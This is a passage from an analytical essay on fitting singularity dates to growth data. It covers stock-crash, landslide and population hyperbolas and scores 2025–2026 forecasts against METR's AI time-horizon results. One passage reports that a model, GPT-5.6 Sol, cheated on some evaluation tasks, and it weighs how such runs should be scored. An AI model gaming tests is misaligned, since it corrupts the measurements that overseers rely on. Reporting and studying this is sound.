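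Some fitted dates look stable because analysts vary only one assumption. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* projects the date at which AI will surpass people at every task length. Using stronger human baselines delayed that date only slightly, but those variations all extrapolate the same hyperbola. Extending the trend in the models' slopes instead moved the date from 2026 to around 2029.

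### Singularity dates for crashes and landslides

Researchers have fitted singularities to other series for decades, often with far more data than METR has. For example, some physicists use curves to predict stock market crashes, in which the price rises towards a singularity at the date of the crash, with oscillations that get faster as it approaches. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, fitted such a curve to 834 days of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. They call a parameter "sloppy" if large changes in it barely affect the fit when the other parameters are adjusted slightly. The singularity date was among the sloppiest of the curve's seven parameters.

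A parameter's apparent sloppiness depends partly on its units, so their simulation is better evidence. They generated 1,000 artificial series from the curve itself, adding errors that persisted from day to day as in the real index. The average estimated date across all 1,000 series was accurate from about 60 trading days before the singularity. This average is well behaved because hundreds of daily prices keep the denominator away from zero. But a forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the estimated date was about half the time remaining. The 95% range for the time remaining ran from zero to twice the true value.

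That was a favourable test, because the curve was the right one and Brée and colleagues had modelled it on the crash it fitted best. On real data, removing the oscillations made the date slightly less precise, and the curve that remains is an ordinary singularity like the ones in AI forecasts. They also criticise the common practice of refitting the curve with different start and end dates and treating the spread of results as a confidence range. The dates vary because the parameter is sloppy, but their spread is not guaranteed to match the actual uncertainty.

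This kind of fit has worked better for landslides. Before some slopes collapse, the speed of the rock rises as 1/(t_c − t), where t_c is the date of collapse, so one divided by the speed falls in a straight line to zero at t_c. In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues studied the Vaiont landslide of 1963, which killed about 2,000 people in the Italian Alps. Using measurements from the 70 days before the collapse, they could have predicted its date to within about a day up to 20 days ahead.

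These predictions were made after the event, and they assumed a singularity. In the friction model used, the slope can reach a singularity only if a parameter, m, is above 1. The predictions used the best fit with m above 1, even when a value below 1 fitted better. Fitting the total distance moved instead of the speed gave values below 1 at all four measuring points, and so no singularity, although both series record the same movement. A second slope, La Clapière in the French Alps, accelerated strongly for two years and then stabilised.

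The Vaiont predictions had two advantages that AI forecasts lack. The friction model fixes the exponent of the speed near a collapse, which removes the trade-off between exponent and date, and the measurements extended close to the singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a study of population and economic series, had neither advantage and had to try critical dates from about 2030 to 2060 to illustrate the uncertainty.

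*Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, which defends such fits, accepts that the fitted date and exponent are very sensitive to noise and to how far the data are from the singularity. Condensed matter physicists, whose work inspired the 2025 fit to METR's horizons, therefore try to take measurements as close to the critical point as possible. AI forecasters cannot choose to measure closer to the singularity, and waiting for later data may not help. Ord suggests treating a singularity date as a time before which some factor missing from the model must take over. If he is right, the data closest to the singularity, which would fix the date most precisely, will no longer follow the curve.

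### When the prior supplies the date

Brée and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimation for parameters like this. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value seemed before the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data under each value. The result, the posterior, gives each value's plausibility after the data. If the likelihood is nearly the same for all values, the posterior is nearly the same as the prior.

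*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve with a singularity as well as its four main trends. The posterior for the singularity date "didn't really move from the prior at all", which the analysis takes to mean that the data contain no information about the date. However, it mentions this result only briefly and does not test how different priors would change its conclusions.

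The 14-model example suggests that the result is not a coincidence. Suppose the growth rate is known and the prior spreads the singularity date evenly over the ten years after the last model. The data then move the median from 5 years after that model to 5.2. If the prior covers 50 years instead, the data move the median from 25 years to about 23. Two forecasters who used the same data with these two priors would still disagree by about 18 years.

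The analyst also can't avoid the choice by treating all future dates as equally likely. As the date moves toward infinity, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, which in the example still has 68% of the best-fitting date's likelihood. An even prior over an unlimited future would therefore leave infinitely more probability after any chosen date than before it, which is the Bayesian counterpart of Fieller's unbounded region. To get a usable answer, the analyst has to decide in advance how quickly late dates become implausible.

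If the posterior matches the prior, METR's data neither support nor undermine the dates the analyst considered plausible, so the match is not evidence against a singularity. A precise-looking range from such a model would reflect the analyst's assumptions, which is why a published date should come with its prior.

### Uncertainty in a model of random progress

Li and colleagues model progress as a sequence of separate improvements at random times, and they reach a related conclusion about the average wait. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, ε is the amount by which r exceeds 1. Without randomness, the expected wait is 1/(εG), which equals q/G because q = 1/ε. The wait grows without limit as ε shrinks towards zero.

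A forecaster may be certain that ε is positive without ruling out values arbitrarily close to zero. A singularity is then certain to occur, but Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is infinite. This is because, for long times t, the probability that the singularity has still not happened is roughly a constant divided by t, so it halves only when t doubles.

To illustrate their theorem, Li and colleagues use a published estimate that implies a 90% interval for r of about 0.72 to 2.1, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The probability that r exceeds 1 is 74%. If it does, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. If a forecaster counted every wait beyond some cut-off as equal to the cut-off, the average would rise by about six months each time the cut-off doubled.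 The median is stable, and a forecast should report it together with the probability of much longer waits. Li and colleagues say that their results are not forecasts of AI development.

Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly would be unsure of the date, because the improvements arrive at random. The amount of uncertainty depends on the size of each improvement. The next table uses r = 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months.

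| Effect of each improvement on capability | Average wait (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 4% |
| 10% gain | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 14% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 37% |
| Tenfold gain | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 65% |

The percentages in the last column stay the same as the singularity approaches. Each improvement raises the rate of later ones by a fixed factor, so the remaining process is always the same as the whole process, only faster. If each improvement doubles capability, the 5% to 95% range for the time remaining is 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. When that doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to one month, the range has shrunk to 2.1 to 7.1 months, but it is just as wide relative to the time remaining.

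More data can reduce the uncertainty about r, but not the uncertainty from the random timing of improvements. If AI progress consists of many small gains, random timing adds only a few per cent, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the parameters. If progress depends on a few large advances, timing matters much more. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free parameter because it doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data.

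In this model, the best forecast of the singularity date keeps moving even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. It drifts later while no improvement arrives and jumps earlier when one does. A forecaster who moves the date earlier after a major advance and later during a quiet period may therefore be using the right curve with the right parameters.

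## What became of earlier singularity dates?

Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to population and economic output since at least 1960, and the best-known singularity date they predicted has passed. World population had grown superexponentially, and the curve fitted the available estimates closely. The prediction failed because rising incomes changed how many children people had, and nothing in two thousand years of population totals suggested that this would happen.

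### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The three electrical engineers assumed that the growth rate rises with population, because people can communicate and cooperate against natural hazards:

(dN/dt)/N = a₀N^(1/q)

Here N is the population and a₀ is a constant. The solution is the hyperbola N(t) = C/(t_s − t)^q. The best fit had q = 0.990 ± 0.009, C = 179 billion (with time in years), and t_s = 2026.87 ± 5.50. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

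The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni publication. Naming the day was a joke, since the fit had an error of five and a half years. But the curve was also part of an argument for limiting births, and the prediction applied only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia.

Because q is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left until the singularity. The table compares the curve with population figures from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). Growth rates are averages over the following decade. The last row uses the United Nations' date for the six-billionth person.

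| Year | Population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Actual growth per year | Curve's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.28 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 3.97 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.03 | – | – |
| October 1999 | 6.00 | 6.83 | – | – |

At first, population was larger than the curve predicted. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and fell below the curve's rate during the 1970s. But population was 13% above the curve by 1970, and the curve did not catch up until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts population ahead in 1994. The size of the population therefore seemed to confirm the curve for nearly two decades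 after the growth rate had fallen too low to fit it.

The curve passed eight billion people in 2003 and reached 179 billion a year before the singularity, but when the date arrived, the world had a little over eight billion. In the final year, the population would have had to double in six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. Li and colleagues show that in a simple model of AI progress, too, any fixed delay in the feedback, however short, prevents a singularity.

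The failure is visible earlier in the growth rate. With q held at 0.99, the time left until the singularity is 0.99 divided by the current growth rate. The peak rate, in 1968, implies a singularity in 2015, and the average rate of the 1980s, counted from 1985, implies one in 2040. By 2020, the growth rate had fallen to about half its peak, which moves the date to 2114.

Von Foerster and colleagues had defended their date by calculating how well earlier observers could have predicted it. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Successive fits therefore converged on the date calculated in 1960, but that doesn't show the date was right. They also noted that the singularity lay only 4% beyond the last observation on a timeline starting at the birth of Christ. Infinitely many of the curve's doublings fall within that 4%, so the extrapolation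 is less modest than it looks.

### Why population left the curve

Kremer, an economist, later gave a reason for the acceleration. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population with more potential inventors should improve its technology faster. In his simplest model, technology A grows at a rate proportional to population p:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is research productivity per person. Kremer also assumed that for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population then rises with technology as A^(1/(1−α)), where α measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Combining the two assumptions gives

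(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is the 1960 equation with q equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual population growth rose by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, with an R² of 0.92. Extrapolating from the 1990 population gives an infinite population around the beginning of 2026, very close to the date predicted in 1960. Yet the growth rate had peaked more than 20 years before the data ended. As with METR's exponential fit, the high R² mostly reflects the size of the overall rise, in this case the rise in annual growth from almost zero to about 2%.

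Other ways of analysing the same data were less decisive. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, R² fell to 0.62 and a standard test gave little evidence of a break in 1970, though the unweighted data did show one. He also let growth depend on a power of population instead of assuming it was proportional to population. His estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and the final year, and he warned that the data did not determine it well.

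Kremer's comparison of isolated regions supports the idea that larger populations invent more, without relying on the shape of a curve. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another around 10,000 BC. If the idea is right, the regions with the most land, which could support the most people, should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans renewed contact. The Old World was the most technologically advanced around 1500, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by land area. The probability of four regions matching by chance is one in 24, or one in 120 if tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants had died out, is added as the fifth. However, five regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate and land quality.

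A fuller version of the model predicts that population growth will stop accelerating. Technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer attributes the recent slowdown to this demographic transition, not to famine or overcrowding. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that stabilising the population would require halving the birth rate, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

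### Adding waves to the hyperbola

In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the singularity at 2052 ± 10 in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They studied population, world output and six stock indices, and found it remarkable that all of them gave roughly the same date. However, they fitted population directly but used logarithms for output and the stock indices, so the shared date comes from two different kinds of growth.

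A plain hyperbola fitted to world population from year 0 to 1998 gave a q of 1.9 and a singularity in 2078. In 1998, that curve was growing by 1.9/80, or 2.4%, a year. The population itself grew from five to six billion between 1987 and 1999, or by about 1.5% a year. The curve matched the long rise but overstated the recent growth rate, which a forecast depends on most.

Johansen and Sornette hoped to determine the date better by adding waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches:

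p(t) = A + (t_s − t)^(−q) · [B + C cos(ω ln(t_s − t) + φ)]

Here A, B and C are constants, ω sets the spacing of the waves, and φ shifts them in time. The cosine completes a cycle whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω). Physicists call this pattern log-periodic because it repeats at equal steps in the logarithm of the time left. With the best-fitting ω of 6.3, the factor is 2.7, so crests might come 270, 100 and 37 years before the singularity. If the waves are real, their narrowing indicates the date of the singularity, even when the average trend does not.

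The waves reduced the typical error to about a quarter and moved the date to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. But they added three parameters to a fit with few data points. Johansen and Sornette argue that A, B and C are not free parameters, because linear equations determine them once the others are fixed. Solving those equations still fits the constants to the data, so they make the curve more flexible.

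The stated error of ten years comes from refitting the curve to eight versions of the population series, made by removing up to three points from either end or adding one. Seven versions gave similar results. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different result and was left out of the error range. Because the versions share most of their data, their agreement is weak evidence of the true error. If the date were as uncertain as in the stock market simulations by Brée and colleagues, its standard deviation would be about half the time left until the predicted date, or 27 years.

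The Dow Jones stock index series is much longer, with about 2,500 monthly values since 1790. A plain fit to its logarithm gave a singularity date of 2068, and a more elaborate log-periodic formula gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette rejected most fits of that formula because their parameters fell outside ranges suggested by earlier work on crashes, so the result depends partly on those ranges. The curve they chose had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

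Johansen and Sornette treated the singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime, not as a forecast of an infinite population. They took the slowdown since 1970 as the beginning of that change, some 80 years early, and considered the discrepancy small because it was only 4% of the period they studied. On this reading, both continued acceleration and a slowdown are compatible with the date, so observations before 2052 can hardly count against it.

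### A random model of world output

Roodman modelled the world's annual economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks push output up or down and affect everything that follows. Chance alone makes a large difference to when output reaches infinity. Among 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one, but had not done so by AD 5000 in others.

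When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047. The 95% confidence interval for that median extends 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69. Roodman notes that his calculations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, so this probability applies only if the equation is right.

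He tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating the next value many times. If the model were correct, the actual values would fall evenly across the range of simulated ones. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the simulated values for each date, and all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Growth over the past 50 years has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history.

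Roodman's fitted trend reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Getting there from about $74 trillion in 2019 would require the world economy to grow by an average of 11% a year, but it grew by less than 4% a year from 2000 to 2019. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

Roodman interprets the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. In one simulation he added natural resources, which growth depletes. Output still accelerated for a long time but then collapsed. A history of accelerating growth is therefore compatible with very different futures.

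### One hyperbola or several eras?

Critics, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel, object that the early data are unreliable and that a model with a few separate eras of growth fits those data as well as a single hyperbola.

Population estimates for the year 1 show how uncertain the early data are. The 1960 curve gives 95 million people, Kremer's table has 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette put the figure at about 300 million. The original fit's 7% error therefore measured how closely the curve matched the estimates collected for it, and those estimates could be wrong by much more than 7%.

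Early output figures depend on population figures. Roodman's series begins with four million people producing $400 each, roughly the minimum needed to live, and he notes that most growth in output until 1800 was growth in population. Hanson (2000) used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who filled a gap in the record using the relationship between population growth and output per person observed from about 1850 to 1950. Finding the same acceleration in output and population is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two independent measurements.

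Hanson described the history of output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. This takes six parameters, a size and a growth rate for each era, while a simple hyperbola has three. Hanson also found that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2050 fitted reasonably well, apart from waves at the transitions between eras. The two descriptions differ mainly in their predictions. If growth comes in eras, the growth rate should stay steady until another era begins, and the eras so far do not determine when.

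Kremer's reply on data quality is strong but limited. Random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He worried more that historians had built their own theories into the figures. But the figures in his main source seemed to reflect an assumption that growth came in bursts followed by pauses, which would work against his model, and three other data sets gave similar results. Average growth was below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then until the year 1, and about 0.07% from then until 1600. Errors in the data could hardly create differences that large. These rates show that growth sped up, but not that it did so smoothly, since the biggest increase coincides with the start of farming.

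Defenders also have an explanation for the recent lack of acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that one economic theory explains both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. For most of history, higher output led to more people, who produced more ideas, but the demographic transition ended that feedback loop. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. Superexponential growth could return if higher output again led to more people or, in Roodman's view, through AI.

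Under this explanation, the proposed mechanism could still be right, but the predicted dates lack support. If acceleration needs a feedback loop that has been broken for decades, a curve fitted to data from before and after it broke cannot predict when the loop will be restored.

### How similar is the AI case?

The biggest difference between population and AI capability is that the past acceleration is more certain for population. On Kremer's figures, population doubled only about four times between the year 1 and 1960, while METR's time horizons have doubled nearly 15 times. But the annual growth rate of population rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.06% to 2%. The growth rate of METR's time horizons has a little more than doubled, judging by its estimates for models since 2019 and since 2024. The population forecast failed even though the acceleration behind it was real. An AI forecast could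 fail in the same way, or because there was no lasting acceleration.

A failure might also take a different amount of time to show. Demographers know today's population to within a few per cent, so they could see a 12% shortfall in 1999. METR's horizons can be wrong by a factor of two, which would hide a much larger gap. But the horizons double in months, while population took decades, so a persistent gap would soon exceed that error.

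Population growth slowed because families had fewer children as they got richer. This has no direct counterpart in AI, since companies do not build fewer AI systems as they get richer, but shortages of computing power, data or money could slow AI progress instead. The earlier forecasts also do not provide a failure rate for singularity dates in general, because they draw on overlapping records of a single world history and the dates in the 2040s and 2050s have not arrived.

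## Which curves predicted the results that came later?

Results from 2026 ruled out the slowest and steepest forecasts of AI time horizons. They did not distinguish a steady four-month doubling time from AI 2027's 10% rule, because the two curves predicted nearly the same horizons. By the time the curves began to diverge, METR's tasks were also too short for the newest models.

### Rates are easier to test than shapes

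Predicting later results is a harder test for a curve than fitting old ones. An analyst can adjust a curve's parameters until it follows the noise in existing data, or try several curves and keep the best, but neither helps it predict results that don't exist yet. Ge and colleagues could score their curves only on the data used to fit them, and they called it critical to check which models forecast later progress best. Few such checks exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists resolved forecasts among the things the field lacks, and recommends systematically comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes.

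Comparing an expert panel's forecasts with later results tests the panellists' judgment rather than a curve, because a panellist can name a number without choosing a functional form. This applies to the forecasts of METR's 80% horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2026.

A curve's forecast can fail because its level, growth rate or shape is wrong. Over a year or so, the growth rate matters much more than the shape. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four adds 1.3 doublings to a one-year forecast, which makes the predicted horizon 2.4 times as long. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, applying the 10% rule instead of keeping the doubling time constant adds only about 0.3 doublings, or 21%. METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so one new result may reveal a wrong growth rate but will rarely reveal a wrong shape.

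### Eight forecasts and three results

The table compares eight curves with METR's 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview in May and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the curves uses data from after November 2025.

The two exponentials and the three AI 2027 paths start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, for which METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes. The exponentials double every seven months, METR's original long-run doubling time, and every four months, roughly the pace since 2024. AI 2027 forecast the 80% horizon, so the table applies its growth to the 50% horizon. It shows the 10% rule with and without AI's help to research, using Lifland's median inputs and both the intended formula and the published one, which contained a bug. The hyperbolas were fitted on LessWrong in August 2025. The S-curve has Ge and colleagues' inflection date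 and a ceiling of about 3.5 hours, from refitting the curve to METR's horizons of the time.

| Curve | Latest data used | February 2026 (hours) | May 2026 (hours) | September 2026 (hours) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's result** | – | 12 (5 to 66) | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) | about 40, on new tasks | measured |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | February 2025 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.1 | arithmetic |
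| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | February 2025 | 7.2 | 12 | 24 | arithmetic |
| 10% rule alone | February 2025 | 6.8 | 13 | 31 | arithmetic |
| 10% rule with intended research speed-up | February 2025 | 8.6 | 19 | 76 | arithmetic |
| 10% rule with published research speed-up | February 2025 | 14 | 52 | about 1,300 | arithmetic |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | August 2025 | about 20 | past its singularity | past its singularity | arithmetic |
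| Hyperbola with q = 3 | August 2025 | 10 | 32 | about 570 | arithmetic |
| S-curve | November 2025 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | arithmetic, from a refitted curve |

The seven-month exponential and the S-curve fell below METR's intervals in both February and May. The change of task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising both curves by the same percentage would still leave them below both intervals.

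Ge and colleagues' two-part model was harder to test, because it predicted levelling off only after July 2026. Its reasoning part reaches half its ceiling in June 2026, so if the base part had already levelled off, the combined horizon could at most roughly double after that, to around ten hours. A 40-hour horizon in September contradicts this, unless METR's new tasks lengthened the horizon about fourfold.

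All the other curves except the hyperbola with q = 2 were consistent with both the February and May results. The intervals were wide enough to include a steady exponential, AI 2027's published path and a hyperbola only six months from reaching infinity. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

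The comparison also depends on which model and date are used. METR measured a time horizon of about six and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was also released in February. That is about half of Opus 4.6's horizon and close to the predictions of both the four-month exponential and the 10% rule. The May column uses the date METR added Mythos to its plot, but METR had tested an early version in March. Using March instead would lower the four-month exponential's prediction from 12 hours to just under 10.

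By September the sharpest curves had predicted horizons that were far too long. The hyperbola with q = 3 predicted a horizon 14 times as long as the measured one, and AI 2027's published path more than 30 times as long. The four-month exponential, the 10% rule alone and the version with the intended speed-up were all within about a factor of two of the measured horizon. The September result is only approximate because it depends on the working week that Faisal reports for METR's new tasks.

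The predictions of the four-month exponential and the 10% rule by itself differ by about 5% in February, 4% in May and 30% in September. Starting the AI 2027 paths in April 2025, when the scenario appeared, instead of February would lower the rule's predictions by a fifth to a quarter. Moving the start date by two months therefore changes the predictions about as much as changing the curve's shape.

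### The singularity dates that have passed

Three of the five singularity dates from the August 2025 hyperbolas have passed: November 6, 2025 (q = 1), May 6, 2026 (q = 2), and November 15, 2026 (q = 3). Two days after the second date, METR added Mythos to its plot with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The failures are evidence against sharp hyperbolas but not against gentle ones, whose singularities come later. They also show that a wrong hyperbola can go undetected until shortly before its singularity. Three months before its singularity, the curve with a q of 2 predicted about 20 hours, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. A hyperbola's predictions differ most from those of other curves in the last few months before its singularity, when the predicted horizons are too long to measure.

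The human-relative forecast is harder to score. It predicted that AI models would be more reliable than METR's human participants on tasks of every length by mid-2026, or by September 2026 in its main version. On the tasks METR had, this happened early. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already had a human-relative horizon far longer than the longest of these tasks.

For longer tasks, the measure gives contradictory results. METR's 50% and 80% horizons determine a model's success curve, which can be compared with the original human curve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and its curve crosses the human one at more than a billion years. For Mythos, assuming a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours, the curves cross at between 275 and 1,300 hours. By this measure, the stronger model, Mythos, is much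 further from surpassing people at every length. This is because its success rate, though higher on all the tasks METR has, falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

The forecast therefore came true on the tasks METR could test, but was not confirmed beyond them. The claim about every task length and the singularity date were both extrapolations. METR's participants were also poorly motivated on long tasks, so the success on existing tasks shows only that AI models outperformed those participants.

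### How AI 2027 scored

AI 2027 is easiest to score on the 80% horizon, which it forecast. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes. For Mythos, Naam gives four hours and other reports give three hours and six minutes. The 10% rule alone predicted about 1.7 hours for February and 3.2 for May. Adding the intended speed-up raises these to 2.1 and 4.8 hours, and adding the published one raises them to 3.4 and 13. The forecast with the published speed-up was therefore about three to four times too high. The rule without any speed-up came close, but so did an exponential with a four-month doubling time, which predicted 1.8 and 3.0 hours.

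In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion started by the user tdo (2025), noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the graph on AI 2027's website showed four hours by the end of the year, and called this strong evidence against the superexponential model. The best 80% horizon METR measured for a model released in 2025 was about 55 minutes, so the graph's figure was more than four times the measured one.

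However, the graph did not come from the model. For the end of 2025, the 10% rule alone gives 81 minutes and a four-month exponential gives 88. Both were too high by about half, so the shortfall was evidence of slower growth but not evidence that growth was exponential. Another commenter pointed out that AI 2027 had also expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75%.

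The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. A later, preliminary grade was about 75%. The scenario places the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the coder would arrive around March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027.

Progress can fall behind an accelerating scenario and still be accelerating, because it could be following the same path more slowly. The trend in the grades is more informative. Suppose AI 2027 had predicted the 10% rule with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and horizons instead doubled every 4.5 months throughout. After one year, they would have reached the point that the rule predicted for month 11, a grade of 92%. The grade would fall to 81% after two years and 71% after three. The actual grade instead rose from 65%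 to 75%, but this is only a slight hint of acceleration because the grades cover more than time horizons and the later one is preliminary.

AI 2027 looks better on some measures and far worse on others. Mowshowitz interprets METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Both comparisons rely on METR's finding, which is uncertain.

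Naam reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at real research work. AI 2027's fast scenario predicted that AI systems would complete tasks that take people months by November 2026. Naam estimates the 80% horizon on companies' own research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On this basis, AI 2027's prediction was too high by a factor of more than 100.

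Much of that gap concerns what METR's tasks measure. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 used METR's scale and expected real work to be harder, but he cites an estimated gap of up to tenfold, much smaller than the one he finds. A constant gap would delay every milestone without changing the shape of the curve, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that METR's series overstates progress on real work. His evidence for this growth covers only a few months at one company.

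### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the old series

METR's series provided little evidence about the curves after May 2026 because it had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had already reported in February that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Fitting a logistic curve to find where the success rate passes 50% requires failures as well as successes. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit.

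Metavert reports that METR had no reliable estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its three estimates were about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

Each way of scoring a cheating run has a flaw. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out avoids both errors but biases the sample if models cheat more on the tasks they find hardest. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs and corrects their scores. This works when few runs are affected, but if a model cheats often on the longest tasks, its measured horizon depends largely on the scoring rule.

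The three estimates cover almost every forecast not yet ruled out, so an analyst could use the same runs to support either steady growth or an approaching singularity. For late June, the four-month exponential gave 16 hours, the 10% rule alone gave 18, the hyperbola with q = 3 gave about 78, and AI 2027's published path gave about 140.

The strongest models are the most likely to be missing from the series, because METR publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, and these models may find the tasks too easy or exploit their scoring. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite can still measure progress at higher success rates. He is right, since Mythos had an 80% horizon of only three to four hours, and METR has more tasks of that length than of longer ones. A series of 80% horizons could therefore continue for longer. But the 80% horizon is also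 sensitive to failures on easy tasks, and in May the four-month exponential and the 10% rule differed by only about 4% on this measure too.

### What the November 2026 tasks add

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 made measurement possible again, but we can't tell from the reported doubling time whether growth is still speeding up. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that used Anthropic's capability index to estimate independently that the most powerful available models had a horizon of 30 to 40 hours, close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Todd assumed that a fixed gain on the index doubles the horizon, so the agreement between his estimate and METR's result supports the link between the index and the horizon but doesn't favour a particular growth curve.

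METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of the eight curves predicted performance on such tasks, because all of them describe tasks whose results software can check.

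The four-month exponential and the 10% rule alone will not differ by a factor of two until January 2027, when they predict horizons of 54 and 111 hours. Even then, METR would need enough tasks that take people several weeks, and reliable human times for those tasks, to distinguish the two curves.

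## Can the causes of AI progress tell us which curve is right?

If the causes of AI progress were well understood, we could use them to predict the shape of the curve instead of choosing between fits that the data cannot separate. The most developed theory of AI progress predicts hyperbolic growth once AI systems do all the research, if the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Nobody knows whether it does, and rising investment or a single better training method would bend the measured curves upward in the same way.

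### AI as its own research workforce

Economists model research as a process in which labour produces ideas and the easiest ideas go first. Ord applies their equation to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β)

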